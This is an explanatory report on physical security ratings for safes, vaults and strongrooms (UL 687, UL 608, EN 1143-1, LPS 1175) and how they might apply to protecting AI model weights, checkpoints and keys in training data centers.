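# Physical security certification for AI training facilities and model weight storage

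## What a physical security rating states and what AI developers need to protect

Physical security certification rates how well a safe, door or strongroom resists intruders. An independent body attacks samples of the product, or inspects the finished room, and awards a grade from a published scale. Banks, insurers and government departments rely on these grades when they store cash, weapons or secret papers. Companies that train large AI models now have a similar problem in protecting their most valuable possession, the files that hold the model weights. These weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies the files can run the model.

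The US research organization RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to steal model weights, several of which begin with a person entering a building. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, found a lack of established standards specifically for AI data center security. The grades used for safes and vaults might help fill that gap, depending on what a grade means and what an AI developer has to protect.

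### The claim behind a grade

A physical security rating means only that a design resisted a specific team using specific tools for a specific length of time. For example, UL Solutions, an American testing company, certifies gun safes at three levels. At the lowest level in its *Anti-Theft Device Testing and Certification*, one technician attacks the safe with common hand tools for five minutes. Passing does not show whether the safe would resist an attack by two people with carbide drills, which UL Solutions tests for at a higher level.

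BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020) gives British building products, including doors, shutters, fences and enclosures, a more compact rating. A letter from A to H indicates the tool kit and the number of attackers, and a number gives the minimum delay in minutes. The delay includes only the time when a tool is at work on the specimen, not rests, tool changes or inspections. A burglar no better equipped than the test team would therefore probably need somewhat longer than the rated delay, though one with heavier tools might need far less.

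BRE Global also excludes explosives, vehicle impact, gunfire, chemicals and thermal shock from its tests, and assumes that the wall around a door is at least as strong as the door. Its testers attack electronics only as far as their tool kit allows, but burglars can use other methods. *Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2025) reports that two researchers found two ways to open safes with Securam Prologic electronic locks. One exploits an unlocking feature for locksmiths and needs no special hardware, and it works however thick the steel is.

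### Who writes, tests, certifies and relies

Every certificate involves four roles. One party writes the standard, which sets the tools, the attack team and the pass mark. A laboratory attacks samples of the product. A certifier then vouches that the product meets the standard. The fourth party, such as an insurer setting a premium or an architect choosing a door, relies on the result, usually without having seen the test.

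One organization may do several of these jobs. For American burglary-resistant safes, ULSE publishes the *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), while UL Solutions tests and certifies anti-theft equipment. BRE Global writes its own standard, tests products against it and certifies them, though insurance surveyors, Heathrow airport and the water industry's trade body helped prepare the text. As part of certification, BRE Global also audits the manufacturer from time to time, because a test of one door in 2020 gives no direct evidence about the doors that leave the factory today.

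*Conformity Assessment Approaches*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), defines certification as the work of a third party. A manufacturer may test its own goods and declare that they conform, but that declaration is not a certificate. ANSI considers a testing laboratory independent if it has no interest in the supplier or the user, so a laboratory that also wrote the standard can still meet this definition.

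Accreditation is a further step. It can mean either formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do its work, or official approval for a secure government room to hold classified material.

### Detection, delay and response

Any barrier can eventually be breached, so the grades are given in minutes. How much that time helps depends on whether anyone knows an attack is under way. Protection engineers distinguish three functions: detection, delay and response. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), US training material on protecting research reactors from sabotage, gives "delay after detection" as the first principle for barriers.

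*MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on designing secure buildings, contains the arithmetic. Suppose an intruder trips the first sensor and still has *n* barriers ahead. The remaining delay is

D = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + m

where each *p* is the time needed to get through one barrier and *m* is the time spent moving between barriers, on the way in and on the way out. Let R be the time from the alarm to the arrival of the guards, including the time someone takes to judge whether the alarm is real. The design works if D is at least as large as R.

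Any barrier the intruder crosses before the first sensor adds nothing to D. A vault door that would hold for half an hour does not help if the only sensor is inside the vault. Moving a sensor outward can therefore increase D more than thickening a door. The delays from successive barriers add up. BRE Global expects that builders who need ten minutes against a well-equipped pair of attackers will more likely use two five-minute layers than one ten-minute layer.

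The required guard response time depends on how the protected material is stored. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI sites that must withstand the most capable states, adopts the US government's limits for rooms holding highly classified intelligence. Guards must respond within five minutes if the material is left out in the room, and within fifteen if it is locked in approved containers. A running cluster looks more like the first case, because staff cannot lock working servers in a safe overnight.

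A product grade supplies only the *p* terms in this sum, because the certifier doesn't know where the buyer will put the sensors or how far away the guards will be.

### Where the weights are

An AI data center contains many accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic of training, along with fast networks that connect them and very large storage systems. Model weights are present in several parts of the data center at once.

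Long-term storage holds both finished weights and checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model partway through training. Operators save checkpoints so that they can resume a run after a failure instead of starting again. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the newest clusters fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a run that has been going for weeks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's survey of existing standards, describes checkpoints as both a recovery mechanism and a portable copy of the model. Training therefore regularly produces copies that could be stolen, and the storage that holds them needs the same protection as the finished weights.

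During training and use, the weights are also held in high-bandwidth memory beside the accelerators. Encryption can protect weights stored on a disk, but chips currently have to decrypt them before computing with them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore consider the compute cores attractive targets for physical attack and call for tamper protection wherever confidential data are unencrypted.

Encryption also creates a key that must be protected, because a thief who has both the key and the encrypted file can recover the weights. A key is typically a few dozen bytes long, short enough to copy onto a slip of paper. Thiergart and colleagues propose that each accelerator keep its keys in a dedicated component that the host computer cannot read.

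The hardware itself needs protection, partly because it is expensive and everything else depends on it. Guo and Tomlinson single out firmware, the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system. An attacker who alters it can keep access to the machine even after the owner reinstalls the operating system or replaces the disk.

Some copies of the weights are outside the data center. Thiergart (2025), in the conference talk *Security*, said weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops and expected developers to scale this back. RAND also considered models that a separate organization runs on its own premises, where the developer does not control physical access.

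The weights of a large AI model can take up more than a terabyte. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), gives the size of its weights as 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters, a little over half a byte for each. Anyone may download Kimi K3, so its weights need no guarding, but they give a public measure for a model of that class. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that their size makes weights unusually defensible, because nobody can memorize them and an attacker will struggle to send terabytes out of a building unnoticed. Size mainly protects against theft over a network, since a burglar who reaches the right machine can copy the weights to a two-terabyte drive that fits in a pocket.

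### Why weights are unlike gold

Vaults suit gold because a thief has to carry it away, so the owner can tell what is missing and may recover it. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original intact, and the owner may not notice. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced and persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them.

A model's owner cannot recall a copy once it has spread. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. The models came from Meta and Mistral. Guarding the remaining copies after such a leak serves no purpose.

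The largest difference for certification is that the theft of any one copy of the weights compromises the whole model. A bank with one weak vault out of ten risks only the contents of that vault, but a developer with ten copies can lose the whole model through the one that is poorly protected. RAND includes "additional (less secure) copies" among its routes of attack. It also defines five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker, and from the second level up it asks developers to gather all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems. Unless a developer does this, a rating for one building is little evidence of how safe the model is.

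### Theft and sabotage

An intruder may also want to sabotage the site, for example by wrecking machines, corrupting a training run, or attacking the power and cooling. RAND limited its study to theft, while the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Foundation for American Innovation treat both theft and sabotage as aims of hostile states.

Thiergart argued in the 2025 talk that sabotage would matter even if rival countries had equally good models. In this argument, once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, progress could speed up so sharply that a developer who lost days or weeks to an attack might never catch up. That depends on a forecast of how fast such research would run, and Thiergart did not claim to know how long a delay would leave a developer permanently behind. Sabotage is a concern even without that forecast, because a long training run is costly and one well-placed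 failure can stop it.

Theft and sabotage call for different defenses, and in one respect opposite ones. A spare checkpoint in another city helps a developer recover from sabotage but gives thieves a second target. The time guards have to respond also differs. Someone stealing equipment or a loaded drive has to get out again, which gives guards more time. A saboteur succeeds on reaching the machine, as does a spy who only wants to leave a transmitter behind. For these intruders, *m* excludes the time needed to get out, so the same building gives guards less time.

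In Thiergart and colleagues' draft, which of the US government's rules for secure rooms a developer must follow depends on whether the developer wants to guard only against the theft of weights and keys or also against sabotage and the theft of research ideas. Readers would not know which of these threats a certificate covers unless it named them.

### Physical routes and network routes

Many of RAND's 38 attack routes don't require visiting the site. Attackers can exploit software flaws, steal passwords, or query a public model enough times to train an imitation on its answers. The physical routes range from entering through an unlocked door to seizing the site by military force.

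Break-ins are the most familiar kind of physical attack. RAND cites a data facility in Chicago where robbers incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment, the fourth break-in there in two years. Quieter methods may better suit someone stealing model weights. At a London office of the Sumitomo Mitsui bank, attackers posing as overnight janitors attached keystroke recorders to computers. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an outsider remote control of a computer cost about $180 when RAND wrote. Maintenance crews, cleaners and suppliers all have reasons to be near the machines and could plant such a device. RAND considers encryption alone insufficient against someone with physical access because the intruder can wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data.

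Equipment also gives off electromagnetic and other signals that someone nearby can sometimes use to recover secrets. Defenses against this are called TEMPEST. RAND describes researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room using $3,000 worth of equipment. The Foundation for American Innovation found that data center standards outside classified settings rarely require adequate TEMPEST protection.

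The physical share of the danger is hard to estimate. Almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches involved a physical element, though RAND cautions that the source may define the term differently. These were ordinary breaches, and states carried out few of them. The experts RAND consulted also disagreed far more about physical attacks than about the usual digital ones.

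A physical security certificate covers at most the physical routes of attack, and a tool-attack grade covers only forced entry. The testers who grade resistance to tools do not try to impersonate a janitor or eavesdrop through a wall, and they have no reason to test whether a stolen password would release the same files. Physical and digital security also overlap, because digital systems now run many locks and cameras. Hackers gained access to hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras, and RAND notes that such access could help burglars find blind spots or switch cameras off. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, by contrast, covers the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, the building, and the power and cooling systems to a separate effort.

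## Timed attack tests for American safes and vaults (UL 687 and UL 608)

The best-known American grades for safes and vaults come from Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL 687 covers burglary-resistant safes, and UL 608 covers vault doors and wall panels. UL began by testing for fire and electrical hazards. William Henry Merrill Jr., an electrical engineer, inspected wiring at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago and set up the laboratory a year later, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. UL wrote its first standard, for fire doors, in 1903, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Underwriters Labs* (2009). In 2022 it split into three organizations: UL Research Institutes, ULSE and UL Solutions.

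### Why insurers wanted a rating

Chicago suffered a wave of burglaries in the winter of 1920–21, and insurers and manufacturers asked UL to write standards for protective equipment. According to Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923), a friendly account to which UL held the copyright, every maker claimed its equipment could defeat burglars, but buyers could not check the claim until a skilled burglar tried to break in. Insurers also had no scientific basis for charging less to a customer with a better vault.

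The Burglary Insurance Underwriters' Association then ruled that its members would lower their rates for new installations if UL had reported favorably on the equipment, which gave manufacturers a reason to take part. Manufacturers pledged their support in May 1921, UL formally began work in September, and by the end of the year it had received 47 systems and devices. Since UL could not hire real burglars, it taught its own engineers to break in. The engineers took ninety seconds to open a lock whose manufacturer had been eager to bet that nobody could defeat it.

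Brearley reports that UL also graded alarm companies and checked more than their equipment. Engineers read the companies' records, stayed with their guards day and night to find out how long they took to answer an alarm, and asked the police whether they gave the companies' calls priority. UL had good reason to check the guards. At a New York warehouse, robbers broke a window to draw guards to the wrong place, then drove to their real target and had six minutes to work there. In the 1920s, UL was thus examining detection, delay and response, though it graded barriers and alarms separately.

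### The ten classes of UL 687

Most of each class name is a code, which Elkins and Farrar (2000) explain in *Department of Defense Physical Security Equipment Guide*. TL means the safe resists tools, TR a cutting torch, and TX explosives. The number is how many minutes the safe resists attack. X6 means the testers may attack any of the six sides; without it, they attack only the door and the front face. A TRTL-30X6 safe withstood tools and a torch for thirty minutes on every side.

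| Class | Where testers attack | Minutes | What they may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Door and front | 15 | Hand and picking tools, portable power tools, grinding points, drills up to half an inch, pressure devices |
| Deposit Safe | Door, front and deposit slot | 15 | As TL-15, plus devices for fishing out deposits |
| TL-30 | Door and front | 30 | As TL-15, plus abrasive cutting wheels and power saws |
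| TRTL-30 | Door and front | 30 | As TL-30, plus a cutting torch |
| TL-15X6 | Whole safe | 15 | As TL-30 |
| TL-30X6 | Whole safe | 30 | As TL-30 |
| TRTL-15X6 | Whole safe | 15 | As TRTL-30, plus impact tools |
| TRTL-30X6 | Whole safe | 30 | As TRTL-15X6 |
| TRTL-60X6 | Whole safe | 60 | As TRTL-15X6 |
| TXTL-60X6 | Whole safe | 60 | As TRTL-15X6, plus nitroglycerin or an equivalent explosive |

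The code does not show every difference between the ratings. A TL-15X6 safe must resist cutting wheels and saws, which testers may not use on a TL-15 safe, so the two differ in more than the strength of the back.

Which of two UL classes protects better can depend on how the safe is installed. JCK's *How Safe Is Your Safe?*, an article in a jewelry trade magazine, ranks TRTL-30 below TL-15X6. A TRTL-30 door has withstood a 30-minute attack that included a torch, while a TL-15X6 safe has been tested on all six sides but never with a torch. JCK's order makes sense if the safe stands in the open, where a burglar can reach the back. If the safe is set in concrete with only the door exposed, TRTL-30 is probably the better choice. European laboratories avoid some of this difficulty by combining tools and time into one score.

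UL once had classes for attacks with a torch or explosives but no ordinary tools. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, a dealer's guide, lists four that UL has discontinued: TR-30, TR-60, X-60 and TX-60. Every current class that includes a torch or explosives also includes ordinary tools. The guide also reproduces insurance categories that sort lighter safes by steel thickness and heavier ones by UL label.

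Organizations that rely on the label set their own limits on what a safe may hold. In 2000 the US Department of Defense allowed up to $50,000 in a TL-15, TL-15X6 or Deposit Safe and larger sums in the other seven classes. Testing all six sides of a fifteen-minute safe evidently did not raise its limit. Jewelers have no fixed limit. An executive at the insurer Jewelers Mutual told JCK that they should first ask their own insurer which safes it would accept for their stock. The higher classes cost much more. JCK reported prices from around 2000 of $2,000 to $10,000 for one maker's TL-15 and TL-30 safes and $30,000 for its TRTL-30X6 models.

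### How a test runs

Before the attack, the testers study the manufacturer's blueprints and may take a safe apart to see how it works. According to *Underwriters Laboratory Safe Testing*, a page by the dealer Safe and Vault Store, they know more than fifty kinds of attack but usually try only the two or three that best suit the design. The rating therefore does not depend on keeping the design secret. Blaze (2004) observes in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* that the safe trade is secretive in other ways but evaluates its products against far more sophisticated attacker models than computer security does.

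Advance knowledge helps most against relockers, which jam the bolts when an attack triggers them, for example by shattering a glass plate inside the door with a drill. A burglar who knows where the plate is can drill around it. Blaze notes that makers of some expensive safes may place the relockers differently in each unit, which forces even an expert to use a slower method.

Two people from UL attack the safe using only the tools allowed for its class. They sometimes travel to the manufacturer because large safes and vault doors are hard to ship, and UL has tested in Japan, Israel and Finland, among other countries. The safe must also meet minimum construction requirements. For TL-15 and TL-30, the body must be as strong as one-inch steel, and the safe must weigh at least 750 pounds or come with anchoring instructions. The maker may leave one hole for wires, at most a quarter inch across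 and with no direct view of the lock.

As in BRE Global's tests, the clock stops whenever no tool is in use, even while the testers replace a broken drill bit, according to *TL Ratings Explained*, a page by the dealer Dean Safe. Elkins and Farrar give the ratings in "man-minutes", which would mean that two people use up a thirty-minute rating in fifteen minutes. UL's vault standard instead uses the term "net working time", which suggests thirty minutes with both testers working.

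The safe fails if, within the time limit, the team opens the door or makes a large enough hole. For TL-15 and TL-30, the hole must measure six square inches (two inches by three) and go all the way through the door or front face. Safe and Vault Store gives a range of two to six square inches for safes in general, so at least some other classes must have a stricter limit. UL Solutions' *Residential Security Container Standard Revised* (2017) gives similar limits for UL's gun safe tests, with six square inches at the middle level and two at the highest. For a vault, a hole counts as an entry only once it reaches 96 square inches (eight inches by twelve).

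These sizes make sense for stopping a thief who wants to pull valuables out or climb in, but they are less suitable for protecting model weights. A solid-state drive would fit easily through a six-square-inch hole, and a cable or camera could fit through a hole much too small for a burglar's arm. Anyone adapting the test for AI hardware would have to choose a new size limit.

### From fifteen minutes to an hour

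Suppose two burglars attack a TL-15 safe. They work for three minutes at a time, then stop for two minutes to change a bit, clear the hole and listen for guards. If they were as skilled as UL's testers, fifteen minutes of work would take 23 minutes, with five bursts of work and four pauses.

Burglars are probably less skilled than UL's testers, and they have no blueprints. If they need twice as much tool time, a TL-15 safe takes ten three-minute bursts and nine two-minute pauses, or 48 minutes, and a TL-30 safe takes 98 minutes. The length of the pauses is invented, but the totals fit the opinion of security experts cited by JCK, who thought a typical burglar could need as much as three or four times the rated time. That would be 45 to 60 minutes for a TL-15 safe and 90 to 120 for a TL-30.

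A site's guards should not count on the extra time, because a gang can overcome much of its disadvantage by buying the same model and practicing on it. A state could easily afford to do this. A planner adding up the delay from each barrier would be prudent to count fifteen minutes for a TL-15 safe.

### Vault doors and wall panels

UL 608 applies the same idea to a room. ULSE's *Burglary Resistant Vault Doors and Modular Panels* (2004) covers both the door and the factory-made panels from which an installer builds the walls, floor and ceiling. It has four classes:

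| Class | Net working time |
|---|---|
| M | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 1 hour |
| 3 | 2 hours |

Vault testers may combine mechanical tools, electric tools and cutting torches. They do not use explosives or the thermal lance, a burning metal pipe fed with oxygen that can cut through steel and concrete. The Class 3 vault test lasts twice as long as the longest safe test, but testers do use explosives on TXTL-60X6 safes.

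Timed tests suited vaults because wall materials were changing. Until 1991 the US government set minimum thicknesses for vault walls, according to the blog post *Bank vault quality control* (2011). By then manufacturers could make thin panels far stronger than thick poured concrete, so thickness was a poor guide to strength. Elkins and Farrar report that a modular vault can weigh up to 84 percent less per unit of floor area than a conventional concrete one. Owners can put some modular vaults on upper floors, take them apart and move them without weakening the panels, or enlarge them later.

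UL 608 is the closest American precedent for grading the walls of a data hall, the room where a data center keeps its computers. The draft SL5 standard sets a time limit for guards to reach material left out in a room. Even a wall of the lowest UL 608 class, M, would hold for three times that long, provided a sensor trips when the attack on the wall begins.

However, a data hall needs many more openings than a bank vault. Power cables, network fiber and cooling pipes or ducts must pass through the walls, and a test of a solid panel does not show how strong a panel is with a duct cut through it. The US military faced this problem with steel cabinets that workers had fitted with fans, air intakes and cable openings to hold rack-mounted communications equipment. Elkins and Farrar say the altered cabinets still resisted attack about as well as the originals, but no longer met the federal specification,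 and users had to keep them inside a vault or similar enclosure when the cabinets held classified equipment.

UL tests a modular vault's panels, but the buyer also relies on joints that a contractor assembles on site. Elkins and Farrar note that the vault reaches its full resistance only if the installer follows the manufacturer's specifications, and that the installer attaches the UL labels afterward. A contractor recommended by the manufacturer therefore often vouches for the finished room.

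Builders who pour concrete vaults on site need a different specification, from the standards body ASTM, which covers types M, 1, 2 and 3 and excludes modular panels. ASTM's *Standard Classification for Bank and Mercantile Vault Construction* (1997) groups types of construction with similar resistance, using whatever test data are available. Such a classification is weaker evidence than an attack test on the product itself, but it may be more practical for a very large building, whose owner will not want testers to cut through a finished wall.

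### What keeps the label valid

On a UL label, "Listed" means that UL tested samples of the complete product, while "Classified" means that it evaluated them only for certain uses or hazards, which the label names. UL does not use the word "approved".

After the test, UL makes occasional unannounced inspections of the factory. If the maker changes the design, UL may have to test a new sample before the changed model can carry the label. UL's early program for fire-resistant safes had more checks. Brearley reports that inspectors measured the insulation in safes at different stages of manufacture, and that at least once a year UL secretly bought each model on the open market and repeated all the tests.

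In the 1990s UL also began reviewing each listed security product every seven years, though it can act sooner if it finds a problem. JCK reports that in July 2000 UL warned jewelers and insurers that two TRTL-15X6 safes bearing the name of the Israeli company Soltam might not give the expected protection, and suspended Soltam's use of the UL label on them.

The lock has a separate rating. Blaze describes Group 1 locks as able to resist for at least twenty hours an expert who tries to work out the combination by feel. Group 1R locks must also resist radiological analysis. Group 2M locks resist an expert for up to two hours, and plain Group 2 locks are considered secure only against people without that skill. A Group 2 lock must have a million nominal combinations, but it tolerates small dialing errors and the last number cannot come from some parts of the dial, so as few as 51,200 combinations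 may be distinct in practice. Blaze says a commercially available robot can try all the combinations of most three-number locks overnight or over a weekend.

According to Elkins and Farrar, in 2000 UL accepted Group 2 locks on every class whose test did not include a torch. Dealers now disagree about the rule. Safe and Vault Store still lists Group 2 for TL-15 and TL-30, while Dean Safe requires at least Group 2M or a high-security electronic lock. The difference matters for stored weights because an expert who opens the lock to copy files leaves little or no evidence. Department of Defense rules did not allow classified material in UL 687 safes, and the government has its own container classes that also rate resistance to quiet entry.

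### Tools improve faster than the standard

Blaze mainly objects to the ratings because a safe's resistance can fall after the test. A better drill or a new technique might open it much sooner than the rating suggests. A burglar may also need longer than the rated time, because the laboratory gives the testers better conditions than a burglar is likely to have. Blaze treats the ratings as guidelines, useful mainly for comparing safes.

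The published standards have changed little. ULSE listed the same ten classes in 2005 as in 2011. Underwriters Laboratories' *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) is the edition now in force, and a February 2020 revision changed only its title page, to show that it remained an American National Standard. A 2022 revision likewise changed only the title page of *Burglary Resistant Vault Doors and Modular Panels* (2004).

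UL's testers can use newer tools than those of 2004 without a change in the text, because much of the tool list consists of broad categories, such as portable electric tools and power saws. The seven-year reviews also help the tests keep up with better tools. Steve Schmit, who ran UL's safe testing, told JCK that burglars' tools kept getting better and that UL therefore had to prove older products again. Manufacturers were improving their safes too, with stronger concrete and with ceramic rods that stop a jackhammer. A new kind of tool is harder to accommodate, because UL would have to add it to the list, and safes that passed under the old list might then fail.

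UL has made a larger change to UL 1037, its standard for gun safes. Until 2016 the standard had only what is now the lowest of its three levels. According to UL Solutions, a panel that included industry representatives then helped add the two higher levels, each with a ten-minute attack test. Makers could still certify products to the old test, and buyers who wanted more protection could ask for a higher level.

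UL's reviews cover the models that manufacturers are selling, so they don't strengthen a safe or vault that a customer already owns. A wall panel may stay in a building for decades. An owner who needs to know how well a twenty-year-old Class 2 wall would resist today's tools would have to commission a new attack test on a similar panel.

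## European and British grades that combine tools and time (EN 1143-1 and LPS 1175)

UL decides in advance which tools its testers may use on a safe and for how many minutes, and the safe passes or fails. European laboratories follow EN 1143-1, the European standard for safes, strongrooms and strongroom doors. They choose tools from a long list, time how long they take to get in, and convert the result into a score in resistance units (RU). National bodies reissue the standard under their own names. BSI's *Secure storage units* (2019) is the British version of the current edition, and the Department of Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reprints the 2012 edition with two local annexes. BRE Global's LPS 1175 keeps the tools and the minutes separate instead of combining them into one score.

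### How an attack becomes a score

After each attack, the laboratory calculates a resistance value:

V = (t × c) + B

Here *t* is the total time in minutes that tools were used on the safe, *c* is the highest coefficient among the tools the team used, and *B* is the sum of the tools' basic values. The laboratory rounds the result up to a whole number.

The coefficient is the number of RU added for each minute a tool is used. It reflects noise, smoke, fumes and anything else that makes it more likely that someone will notice the burglary. Small hand tools have a coefficient of 5 RU per minute, and the heavier categories have coefficients of 7.5, 10, 15 and 35. Testers may use the 35-unit tools only on strongrooms and their doors. The basic value is added once for each tool and reflects how hard it is to obtain the tool, get it to the site and know how to use it. In the 2012 edition, the basic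 value is 0 RU for a small screwdriver, 25 for a 1,350-watt building hammer and 245 for an 11,000-watt wall saw.

The highest tool coefficient applies to the whole attack, including time spent using tools with lower coefficients. If a team saws by hand for ten minutes and then runs a drill with a coefficient of 35 for one minute, each of the eleven minutes counts for 35 RU. Testers looking for the lowest score therefore avoid a high-coefficient tool unless it saves a lot of time.

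As in the American tests, the clock runs only while a tool is at work, but that includes pulling out a jammed drill bit. No more than two people may work on the safe at once. For two-handed hammers, the timekeeper counts blows instead of minutes. Each blow counts as one to four seconds, and the team gets at most 250 blows in an attack. The team may not pick or manipulate the lock. A separate standard, EN 1300, grades locks.

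A safe gets one score for partial access and another for complete access. For partial access, the team must make a hole that lets through a rigid test block, such as a cylinder 125 mm across, about wide enough for an arm. For complete access, the team must make a hole for a larger block, such as a cylinder 350 mm across, remove the door, or open it by at least 300 mm. The hole for partial access has about three times the area of the six-square-inch hole that fails an American TL-15 safe, so the European score is an even poorer guide to how soon a thief could reach a solid-state drive.

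A safe must reach both scores for its grade and carry the right locks:

| Grade | Partial access (RU) | Complete access (RU) | Locks (number and EN 1300 class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 1 A |
| I | 30 | 50 | 1 A |
| II | 50 | 80 | 1 A |
| III | 80 | 120 | 1 B |
| IV | 120 | 180 | 2 B |
| V | 180 | 270 | 2 B |
| VI | 270 | 400 | 2 C |
| VII | 400 | 600 | 2 C |
| VIII | 550 | 825 | 2 C |
| IX | 700 | 1,050 | 2 C |
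| X | 900 | 1,350 | 2 C |

Strongrooms need only the score for complete access, and their grades continue to XI (2,000 RU), XII (3,000 RU) and XIII (4,500 RU). These figures come from the 2012 edition. BSI's list of the 2019 changes does not include the formula.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory attacks a safe whose maker hopes for Grade IV. The tool values below come from the 2012 edition, but the times are invented.

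The team breaks through the wall with the 1,350-watt hammer in 7.5 minutes and spends another 2 minutes cutting the steel reinforcement with small bolt cutters. The hammer has a coefficient of 10, which also applies to the time spent with the cutters. The hammer's basic value is 25, its chisel bit adds 4, and the cutters add nothing.

V = (9.5 × 10) + 29 = 124 RU

That is enough for Grade IV, which needs 120 RU for partial access. The team leader then wonders whether a lighter hammer would do better. An 800-watt model has a coefficient of 7.5 and a basic value of 11, plus 3 for its bit. The work now takes 12 minutes, including the same 2 minutes with the cutters.

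V = (12 × 7.5) + 14 = 104 RU

The slower attack has the lower score because the lighter hammer is quieter and easier to carry. For complete access, the team returns to the big hammer and takes 16 minutes in total, which scores 189 RU, above the 180 that Grade IV requires. But the lowest result determines the grade, so the safe is only Grade III.

### How many minutes a grade is worth

Guards need to know how long a barrier will hold, and a score in RU does not tell them directly. Rearranging the formula gives a minimum for any particular set of tools:

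t ≥ (V − B) / c

where V is now the score that the grade requires. Against small hand tools with no basic value, a Grade III safe should hold out against complete access for at least 120 / 5 = 24 minutes of tool time. A large cutting torch, burning up to 750 liters of oxygen a minute, has a coefficient of 15 and a basic value of 42. Against that torch the same grade guarantees only about five minutes, and Grade I guarantees about half a minute.

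Most of the Grade I safe's score in that case reflects how hard it is to bring a large torch to a burglary. That is reasonable for ordinary thieves, but a foreign intelligence service would have much less trouble getting the equipment. A planner worried about such a service should ignore the basic values and count only the minutes.

BSI allows designers to use the grades when planning a security system, and expects that real burglaries may take considerably longer than tests. It also acknowledges that test results depend on the testers' skill. Testing by machine might reduce the variation this causes. The 2012 and 2019 editions use the same sentence to describe machine tests as under development.

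### Explosives, core drills and newer tools

The ordinary grade covers attacks with tools. A manufacturer who wants to show more can apply for extra letters after the numeral.

For the EX mark, available from Grade II upward, testers put 70 to 200 grams of high explosive in the middle of a safe, lock the door and detonate it. They then attack what is left. A Grade IV safe must still score 9 RU for partial access, which is less than two minutes of work with small hand tools. At every grade, the score required after the explosion is about a twentieth of the score for complete access, so the EX mark mainly shows that the explosion alone did not open the safe. On a strongroom, testers may first make holes for the charge, which can take up to a quarter of the grade's score. A similar GAS test uses acetylene and oxygen on safes in cash machines.

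The CD mark covers diamond core drills, which cut a round plug out of a wall. Safes can earn it from Grade IV and strongrooms from Grade VIII. A safe must score 1,000 RU against the drill, roughly an hour of drilling, and a strongroom must score 10,000 RU. In the heaviest category, the drill and a short bit together have a basic value of 315 and a coefficient of 35, so 10,000 RU amounts to more than four and a half hours of drilling.

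A Grade VIII strongroom without the CD mark needs only 825 RU against any attack, so it could earn its grade even if a core drill got through in about fifteen minutes. The CD mark may matter more than the grade to someone choosing thick concrete walls.

The 2019 edition added a T2 mark for products that laboratories have also tested against a list of newer tools. The mark is one way to deal with improvements in burglars' tools, a problem UL also faces. Products that passed the old test keep their grades, and buyers worried about the newer tools can ask for T2.

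### From the laboratory to the certificate

A manufacturer may sell one safe design in a dozen sizes, and attacking all of them would be slow and expensive. The *Type Test Guide* (2018) from the European Certification Body (ECB), a Frankfurt company that awards the ECB-S mark, has the laboratory pick the critical ones. It suggests testing the smallest or tallest model, or the one whose bolts are weakest for its size, along with the most vulnerable lock on the manufacturer's list.

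The samples must arrive at least two weeks before the test, with complete drawings. The laboratory compares the samples with the drawings as far as it can without cutting the samples open, and tells the maker about any difference. This makes it harder to submit a sample stronger than the safes that customers will buy. The European Certification Body (2026) also requires the maker to document the position and size of every hole and how any prefabricated panels join.

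Next, the laboratory writes a plan of attack. For a free-standing safe, it might include cutting through the wall and the door with different tools, driving in the bolts, wedging the door open, or making a small hole and working on the door from inside. Staff must record why they chose some methods and rejected others. They may change the plan as they learn how the safe behaves.

ECB requires the laboratory to find the most effective tool that the standard permits. If the test leader thinks an attack went badly, the team may repeat it as often as necessary. The laboratory can also calculate how long an attack would have taken if the team didn't carry it out in full. For example, if the team drilled two holes and burned two more with a torch, the laboratory can work out the time for drilling all four. The safe's maker may watch all of this. The procedure is probably a tougher test than UL's,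 because UL's testers usually try only two or three methods.

The laboratory sends a report to the European Certification Body (ECB), which decides whether to issue the certificate. The people who attack the safe are therefore separate from those who approve it, though both charge for their work. ECB's *Recognized bodies for Burglary Resistance Products* (2019) lists Applus+ in Spain and Istituto Giordano in Italy among the recognized laboratories. ECB is accredited as a certifier by DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, according to DAkkS's *Annex to the Accreditation Certificate D-ZE-11146-01-00* (2021). Other European certifiers also do the testing. The German company VdS tests safes with its own engineers and more than 250 tools and then certifies them, according to its *Minimise insurance risks*. It also takes part in comparative tests with other certifiers, which help to show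 whether different laboratories would give the same safe the same score.

An ECB-S certificate lasts four years, under the European Certification Body (ECB)'s *Certification Guideline* (2025). The maker can extend it only if the product complies with the current standard. Auditors visit the factory twice a year, or once if they have found no faults, and may come unannounced. ECB can take safes from the production line, the warehouse or the open market and test them again. It can fine a maker up to €25,000 for breaking the rules, or withdraw the certificate. If an outside firm repairs a certified safe, the ECB-S mark must be removed.

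### Grading a strongroom from samples

Contractors build strongrooms on the customer's site, so a laboratory attacks a specimen instead of the finished room. The specimen must contain every kind of joint and assembly that could affect the result. Testers must get through the wall at least once, and they make further attempts on the floor, the ceiling or any other part they expect to be weaker. The door has its own test and certificate.

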